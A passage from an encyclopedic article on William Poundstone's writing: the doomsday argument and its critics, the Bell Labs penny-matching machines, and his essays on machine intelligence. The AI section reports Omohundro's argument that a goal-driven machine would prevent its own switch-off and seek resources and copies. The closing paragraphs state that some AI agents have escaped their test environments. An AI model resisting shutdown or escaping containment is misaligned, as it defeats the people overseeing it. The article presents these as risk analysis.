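| Births, Scientific American's figures | 886 years | 295 to 2,659 | 23 to 35,000 |

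The extra 17 billion births lengthen the forecast by about a century. The Scientific American article *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* sounds more hopeful but describes nearly the same odds. It gives a 95 percent chance that humanity will go extinct within 17,100 years, while Poundstone's forecast gives a 50 percent chance within 760 years.

All the birth-clock figures assume that births continue at today's rate. The physicist Holger Bech Nielsen, who also devised a version of the argument, pointed out that a sharp fall in the birth rate could postpone the end. At 13 million births a year, Poundstone's median would be 7,700 years. Poundstone finds it hard to see this as good news, since the cause might be a catastrophe that leaves a handful of survivors. But births could also fall because people live far longer. Nick Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter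 of *Anthropic Bias* (2002), notes that if people lived much longer, humanity could survive for millions of years with the same number of births.

### The Carter and Leslie version

According to Bostrom, the astrophysicist Brandon Carter was the first to think of the doomsday argument but did not publish on it, and the philosopher John Leslie was the first to set it out clearly in print, in 1989. Leslie starts from whatever you already believe about humanity's prospects and uses Bayes' theorem to revise it. Bostrom gives an example with just two possibilities, in which your place in the order of births is about 60 billion:

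| | 200 billion humans in all | 200 trillion humans in all |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 5% | 95% |
| Chance that a random human has exactly your place | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |
| Revised probability | 98% | 2% |

Your place in the birth order is a thousand times as likely if the smaller total is correct, which raises the odds of that total from 1:19 to 1,000:19. Using 100 billion past births instead of 60 billion would not change these odds, because both numbers fit within either total.

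The result depends heavily on the prior. Someone who first gave the smaller total one chance in a million would end up giving it about one in a thousand. So Leslie claimed only that the risk is greater than we had thought, and he hoped people would respond by reducing it, for example through nuclear disarmament.

Gott's version of the argument leaves no room for personal priors, which can make it the more hopeful one. In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, Monton and Kierland give the example of people who see almost no hope of intelligent life lasting another million years. Gott's rule, applied to calendar time, gives a one in six chance that it will.

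### Poundstone's verdict

Poundstone endorsed Gott's version. He wrote in his FAQ that it contains no "error" (the quotation marks are his) and that "given its modest assumptions", its predictions are "valid statements of probability". On this view, anyone who grants the assumptions should accept the odds, but Poundstone does not say that the assumptions are true. He treats 760 years as an even bet rather than a predicted date.

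Poundstone did not find the odds very shocking. He thought that anyone who worries seriously about nuclear war, bioterrorism, climate change and AI might consider an even chance of surviving another 760 years "pretty good". When people asked how long humanity had left, he gave them the figure and was surprised at how often they seemed relieved, since it suggested that no one they knew would be affected. He ends the book by urging care, on the principle that the "first rule of defying the odds is to never deny the odds."

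One assumption is self-sampling, which means reasoning as if you were a random member of the human race. Another is the prior. In its Bayesian form, Gott's rule treats every tenfold range of possible totals as equally likely beforehand, so a final count between one and ten trillion people is as likely as one between ten and a hundred trillion. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Reasoning about doom*, tries a different prior that makes every total up to 10^100 equally likely. Self-sampling still raises the probability of smaller totals relative to larger ones, but there are so many more large totals that the median is roughly 10^55 people. That number isn't credible either, but it shows that self-sampling by itself doesn't produce a figure like 760 years.

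Gott's version also assumes that humanity will end at some point. *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (Monton and Roush, 2001) calls this assumption illegitimate.

### Early humans and random humans

Leslie told Poundstone that "you very seldom get papers saying somebody is right", so the number of published refutations proves little. One of the simplest is that the millionth person ever born, using Gott's reasoning, would have been 95 percent confident that fewer than 20 million people would ever live, but about 100 billion have.

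The reply is that a method with 95 percent confidence should fail 5 percent of the time. If everyone in history bets that the total number of births will be less than 20 times their own place in the birth order, the first 5 percent lose and everyone else wins. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, compare the early human to someone born in Monaco who knows nothing else about the populations of countries. That person should think it 75 percent likely that Monaco has more people than the United States. The reasoning is sound although the conclusion is false, and few people would reach that conclusion because few are born in Monaco. This answers the arithmetical part of the objection.

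The doomsday argument doesn't show that you should regard yourself as a random human. Scientific American explains the argument with two drums of numbered tickets, one holding a hundred and the other a billion. If you draw number 14, it almost certainly came from the smaller drum. But you drew that ticket at random, whereas nobody drew you from a drum of past and future people. Brewer and colleagues answer that equal probabilities don't require a random process. If a prize is behind one of three doors and you have no clue which, you can give each door a probability of one third without assuming that anyone placed the prize at random. *Against Self-Location* (2024) makes the weaker claim that reasoning this way is rationally permitted but not required, and on that view nobody is rationally required to accept the doomsday argument.

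Schwarz offers a harder case. Suppose we have built a device that will either kill everyone or ensure that we survive across the planets for millions of years. It kills everyone if a certain unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even. The sensible prior is 50 percent. But a self-sampler who notices how early in human history we would be if we survived that long must conclude that the digit is almost certainly even. It is hard to believe that the order of our births could be such strong evidence about a constant of physics, and this is a better reason for doubting self-sampling than the mistakes of early humans.

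### The reference class

Even someone who accepts self-sampling has to decide which group to count, called the reference class. It might include Neanderthals, intelligent aliens, or descendants who are partly machines, and the forecast depends on who is included.

Leslie replied that a different reference class answers a different question. You would count only two-armed humans to estimate how long they will last, but you could also count descendants with godlike intelligence if you wanted the estimate to include them. Brewer and colleagues reach a similar result mathematically. You can run one calculation for *Homo sapiens* and another for the whole genus *Homo*. The second involves more past births and predicts more future ones, but the two don't conflict because the second prediction is about the genus. They argue that substantive conclusions do not depend on the class, provided that it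 is large enough for the question. They give an intuitive case for this and leave the formal theory for later work.

This removes the charge of inconsistency but makes the forecast less alarming. Bostrom observed that many experts expected machines with human-level thought within decades, so the boundary of the class could matter soon. The class of beings like us could end through extinction or because our descendants had changed so much that we no longer counted them, and Poundstone's figure of 760 years covers both possibilities.

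### The self-indication assumption

Some critics accept the doomsday shift but say that your own existence is evidence that cancels it. Under the self-indication assumption, the fact that you exist favours hypotheses with more observers. In Bostrom's example, 200 trillion people would provide a thousand times as many chances for you to exist as 200 billion would. Your existence therefore multiplies the odds of the larger total by 1,000. Your place in the order of births then divides them by 1,000, which returns the probability of the smaller total to the original 5 percent.

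The assumption is attractive because the cancellation is exact, but it leads to the "presumptuous philosopher" problem. A philosopher who adopts it must strongly favour any theory that fills the universe with observers, even before seeing any astronomical evidence. Brewer and colleagues describe a related method, devised by Radford Neal, that also avoids the doomsday shift by considering only the probability that somebody with your memories exists. They apply it to Alice, who has spent her life in a jail cell. If her prior for how often life arises is spread evenly over many powers of ten, she could conclude with 99.9 percent confidence, just from existing, that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand.

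Their own method adds the probability that Alice, out of all observers, is the one doing the reasoning. This removes her confidence about life on other planets but brings back the doomsday shift. Critics can avoid the shift by leaving out that step, but then Alice becomes confident about life on other planets by reasoning alone. The dispute doesn't undermine Poundstone's conditional verdict, because he grants self-sampling from the start, but it does make his word "modest" harder to defend.

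### Caves and the dogs

Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, objected to Gott's rule itself. He agreed that the rule holds for something whose age you don't know, since half of all such things are in the first half of their lives. But once you learn the age, he argued, you should start from what you already believed about how long such things last, rule out every duration shorter than the present age, and keep the relative odds of the rest. If you are locked in a room with a timer that releases poison gas after 30 minutes, and it reads 20, Gott's rule gives you a two-thirds chance of at least 10 more minutes, even though you have exactly 10. The rule also gives a woman at her 50th birthday party a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

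Monton and Kierland thought Caves was uncharitable to Gott, who had said that real data about how long a thing lasts should override his rule. They defended the core of the rule with an example in which you visit a park full of geysers, knowing nothing about geysers, and learn from signs that one has been shooting for minutes and another for years. It seems reasonable to expect the second to go on longer. Gott told Glanz (2000), in *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*, that the formula may be the best estimate available when prior information is weak, and gave the duration of intelligent species as an example.

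To test Gott's confidence, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and had the list notarized in December 1999. Six of the dogs were over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each an even chance of living to twice its age, and Caves offered to bet him $1,000 on each of the six that it wouldn't, giving Gott two-to-one odds. By his rule, Gott could expect to win $3,000 and had only an 11 percent chance of losing money overall. He refused. In Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000), he called the bet biased and said that his rule would work for a dog picked at random from the 24. He added, "I don't do bets." Caves (2008) reported in a follow-up that all six dogs had died by the middle of 2008.

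Gott was right that Caves had chosen the old dogs on purpose. But his defence concedes a lot, because Gott himself makes predictions about single things of known age, including humanity. His successes are also weaker evidence than they look, because his 95 percent ranges are very wide. In 1993 he made predictions for 44 New York shows, and all 37 that had closed by 2001 did so within those ranges. For a show that has run for a year, the range is from nine more days to 39 more years.

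By 2008 the two sides were closer than the quarrel suggests. Caves conceded that Gott's rule is "your best bet" when you can identify no time scale at all. The remaining question is whether humanity is such a case. We know how long dogs live, but not how long technological species last. Bostrom still rejected Gott's version because we have plenty of other information about our future, such as the risks of particular weapons. That information is poor for the centuries ahead, but it has some value. The 760 years is therefore best treated as a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at the risks, and it should be revised as evidence about them comes in.

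### Reviews

Kirkus Reviews gave the book a starred review and called it an "amusing, entertaining effort to answer the unanswerable", but warned that there is perhaps "less than meets the eye" because the results are always probabilities. The review excerpted in RealClearBooks' *How Much Time Do We Have Left?* praised Poundstone for arguing persuasively for one point of view and then for its opposite. Gott, who was not a neutral judge, called the book "very interesting and definitive" in a blurb on the publisher's page. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, also wrote a blurb and interviewed Poundstone for the magazine's podcast episode *William Poundstone — The Doomsday Calculation* (2019).

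BroBible's *Expert Predicts The Human Race Will Become Extinct* included "In The Next 760 Years" in its headline, but the Vox essay passage it quoted gives humanity an equal chance of lasting longer.

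## What he has written about thinking machines, 2014 to 2026

Poundstone's *Rock Breaks Scissors* (2014) is about how badly people imitate chance, and how others can use this to predict what they will do. Oneworld published it in Britain as *How to Predict the Unpredictable*. Some of its main evidence comes from machines that Bell Labs engineers built in the 1950s to guess a person's next move. Poundstone told MathTango that he had considered the title "The Outguessing Machine", but it suggested that only machines could predict people's choices, when people can do much of this in their heads.

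### The guessing machines

The machines played matching pennies, a game in which two players secretly choose heads or tails. One player scores if the choices match, and the other scores if they differ. A player who chooses by tossing a fair coin will win half the rounds on average, whatever the other player does, so a machine can win in the long run only if its opponent's choices follow a pattern.

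David Hagelbarger built the first machine. In his 1956 paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, he suggested that a computer that could adjust to changing conditions might be valuable to the telephone industry, because its many customers have changing needs. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how the machine worked. Three facts defined the situation before each play: whether the machine had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it had won the last play. For each of the eight possible situations, the machine kept a count of whether repeating or changing would have won in the past. The count stopped at three in either direction, so recent plays soon outweighed old ones.

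The machine followed this count if it had won both of its last two plays in the same situation, followed it three times out of four if it had won one of them, and played at random if it had lost both. Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, according to *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019). That is only 53.3 percent, but a machine playing at random would have had less than one chance in ten billion of doing so well.

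Claude Shannon, whose information theory underlies the Kelly formula, built a simpler machine with about half as many relays. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes the 1953 memo in which he described it. Shannon's machine also used eight situations, but defined them by the human player's wins and choices. In one situation, the player chooses left and loses, then switches to right and loses again. If the player switched the last two times this happened, the machine predicts a switch back to left. If the player switched once and stayed once, it guesses at random. The machine needed to store only the player's last two responses in each situation, which accounts for the 16 bits of memory that Steven Poole mentions in *Book review*, his South China Morning Post review of Poundstone's book.

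The engineers at Bell Labs then built an umpire machine so that the two could play each other. Over several thousand games, Shannon's machine won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues recreated the contest in software with ten games of 200 plays. Hagelbarger's machine was ahead in three games after 50 plays, but Shannon's won all ten, by an average of 113 to 87. The researchers also wrote a program that searches the whole game for longer repeated patterns, and it beat both older designs by about the same margin.

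Poundstone said in Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014) that Shannon was the only person who could beat his own machine. Shannon ran its program in his head, worked out what it would predict, and did the opposite. Most people can't do this, and newer programs are harder to follow. One by Tian and colleagues estimates how many steps ahead a player is reasoning, and it beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

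### From coin tosses to customers

People fall into similar patterns when nobody is playing against them. In the 1930s the Zenith Radio Company broadcast a test of telepathy. People in a Chicago studio concentrated on a sequence of five symbols, such as OXXOX, and listeners at home wrote down what they thought they had received. In the first few broadcasts most listeners were right. Louis Goodfellow, a psychologist who worked on the show, suspected that they were making up sequences and that most people make up the same ones. When he asked subjects to invent five coin tosses, 78 percent began with heads. The favourite sequence among Zenith's listeners was the equivalent of heads, heads, tails, heads, tails. They chose it nearly 30 times as often as five tails, although a fair coin produces each sequence once in 32 tries on average. The listeners seemed telepathic only when the studio happened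 to send a popular sequence.

Poundstone saw a direct link between Goodfellow's discovery and the way companies now predict their customers' behaviour. He told Mother Jones that many everyday decisions are "incredibly predictable, provided you've got a little bit of data". His book retells a New York Times story about a Minnesota father who complained that the retailer Target had sent his teenage daughter advertisements for baby goods. He later apologised because she was in fact pregnant, which Target had inferred from her purchases.

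The penny-matching scores support a weaker claim than "incredibly predictable". Hagelbarger's machine was wrong almost half the time, and Poole thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that such machines outsmart people. Shoppers may well be easier to predict, since they aren't trying to be unpredictable and Target has far more than 16 bits of data about each of them. But the story of the pregnant teenager is one success, and it doesn't show how many women received the same advertisements by mistake. The stronger point is that a small advantage is worth a lot to anyone who can use it many times. Under the Kelly formula, Hagelbarger's machine could stake 6.5 percent of its bankroll on every even-money play.

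### "Can Submarines Swim?"

In 2015 Poundstone wrote one of the 186 replies to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* Edge had also asked whether AIs would have feelings or expect civil rights. He took his essay's title from what he called his favourite aphorism by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who considered the question of whether machines can think about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. A submarine crosses the sea whatever we call its way of moving. Shannon answered the same question with "You bet. I'm a machine and you're a machine", according to Boing Boing.

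In *Can Submarines Swim?* (2015), Poundstone says he at first thought the fear of AI was overblown. He argues that people keep judging machine intelligence by how closely it resembles their own. Once they imagine a machine with human feelings and free will, they can easily imagine it misbehaving, like Frankenstein's monster. But he thinks machine intelligence could develop in many other directions, and writes that machines "can be anything we design them to be". Computers have done best at things people do badly, such as sorting long lists. He sees no clear practical reason why a machine would ever need emotions, an inner dialogue, the ability to pass for human under long questioning, or a wish for legal rights.

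He then argued that this freedom of design was a reason to worry, because some people will want human-like machines whether or not they are useful. Honda, Sony and Hitachi were already spending heavily on cute robots that had no concrete value beyond publicity. Poundstone attributed this to technology enthusiasts having grown up watching robots in films. He believed that people eventually make almost anything they can imagine if it is physically possible and reasonably cheap. The first human-like machines might be harmless, but the technology would get cheaper and reach hobbyists, hackers and campaigners for "machine rights", some of whom would want to create machines with wills and interests of their own. Terrorists, rogue regimes and intelligence agencies might build worse ones. He concluded that AI "which turns on its creators" is "something worth taking seriously".

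The weakest step in Poundstone's argument is his claim that people make almost anything they can. Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who also answered Edge's question, pointed out that earlier worries about recombinant DNA and synthetic viruses had usually led to treaties and protocols that steered the research. Poundstone could reply that a few people are enough to break such rules, and that breaking them gets easier as the technology gets cheaper. But he also gives no reason to expect that a hobbyist's robot with a will of its own would be very capable, and it would be a serious danger only if it were.

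### Danger without feelings

Other replies to Edge described a danger that doesn't depend on anyone wanting a human-like machine. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, collected excerpts from 32 essays by computer scientists and software engineers in *What to think about machines that think* (2015). One was by Steve Omohundro, who argued that nearly any goal gives a capable machine the same few subgoals. A machine told to make as many paperclips as possible would make fewer if someone switched it off, so preventing that serves its goal. More computing power, more money and copies of itself would also help. The machine needs only the ability to work out what leads to more paperclips, not greed or a fear of death.

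Stuart Russell added that AI researchers had treated a system's goal as something that comes from outside it and isn't its fault. A machine can then make excellent decisions in pursuit of the wrong goal. If it is more capable than people, Russell wrote, the result could be "species-ending". Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that greater intelligence would not correct the mistake, because what a mind wants is separate from what it knows. Two machines could agree on every fact about the universe while one prefers a happy civilisation and the other paperclips.

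These arguments undermine the reassuring half of Poundstone's essay. He was right that a useful machine doesn't need emotions, but it does need goals, and Omohundro's argument requires only that. It also isn't obvious that machines can be anything we design them to be. In their reply, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan observed that programmers understand each step a program takes but can't work out its behaviour from billions of such steps. The two views also call for different precautions. If the danger comes from human-like machines, most of it would disappear once everyone stopped building them, but if it comes from badly chosen goals, an ordinary company could create it with a program for running a factory.

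Roger Schank took Poundstone's starting position, writing that people had nothing to fear from a robot servant because computers don't have human needs. Omohundro's argument is a direct objection to this, because even a robot without needs can't do the housework when it is switched off.

The better objections in Bensinger's collection concern ability. Peter Norvig doubted that intelligence is a "monolithic superpower". He had spent an hour thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and was fairly sure that a mind a thousand times faster would have failed too. Some mathematical problems also need more computing power than anyone will ever have. This is a good argument against expecting a machine to do everything, but a more limited machine could still do great harm. Rodney Brooks noted that a program could correctly label a photograph of a baby with a stuffed toy without understanding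 most of what a person would. He called fears of runaway AI "not even remotely well grounded". His objection depended on what machines could do in 2015, and they can do far more now.

### AI in *The Doomsday Calculation*

Poundstone returned to AI in the last part of his 2019 book, and it also comes into his discussion of whether we live in a computer simulation. He traces the modern form of that idea to Stephen Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002), which treated it as something physicists might test, perhaps by looking for "pixelization" at the smallest scales. Nick Bostrom's simulation argument of 2003 relies on counting instead. Bostrom holds that at least one of these statements is true:

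- Almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors.
- Almost no civilisation that can run such simulations runs many of them.
- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Let f be the fraction of civilisations that reach this ability and N the average number of simulated histories each of them runs. If every history contains about the same number of people, the simulated share of all people is fN/(fN + 1). If one civilisation in a hundred reaches this ability and runs 1,000 simulations, fN is 10, and 10 out of every 11 people are simulated. Bostrom then reasons much as a self-sampler does. If you can't tell whether you are simulated, you should think it about 91 percent likely that you are.

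Poundstone remarks that this "takes strong AI as a given" and that Bostrom's trilemma might better be called a "quadrilemma". Strong AI here means that a program can have a mind. If Searle was right about the Chinese Room, simulated people would have no experiences, and anyone who has experiences could be sure they were not simulated. All three of Bostrom's statements could then be false. So Poundstone is right that there is a fourth option, though Bostrom had stated the assumption openly.

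Poundstone also discusses the singularity, a supposed point at which technology, usually self-improving AI, changes human affairs beyond prediction. He traces the term to von Neumann and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and suggests that the singularity "could be another name for doomsday". His quotation from Ulam makes this sound more natural than it is, because it says that human affairs "could not continue" beyond the singularity but omits Ulam's qualifier, "as we know them". Life could change completely without ending, as Poundstone allows on his closing pages, where he calls the singularity "a boundary of the reference class", meaning that our successors might no longer count as people like us.

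Poundstone also listed AI among the dangers that make a 50 percent chance of surviving another 760 years look good. But the doomsday argument covers extinction from any cause, so it gives no probability for AI in particular. On his figures, Gott's rule gives about a 1 percent chance that humanity will end within ten years and about a 12 percent chance within a century, from all causes together. Arguing that the risk from AI alone is higher or lower than that requires evidence about AI.

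*The Doomsday Calculation by William Poundstone*, a 2023 review on the blog Antick Musings, found the AI chapters clear but the danger remote. The reviewer wrote that language models are "input-driven tools" that produce plausible text and are "not self-directed", and that even the pessimists had to assume a sudden leap from such tools to a mind that makes its own plans. The reviewer also blamed the Turing test for encouraging people to treat anything that talks like a human as equivalent to one, which is close to Poundstone's own complaint in 2015.

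As of late 2026, AI agents working on their own often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some have got out of the environments where developers were testing them. The reviewer's description no longer fits these systems, although they don't need a human-like will to behave this way.

Poundstone's known statements about the dangers of AI date from 2015 and 2019, before today's systems existed.
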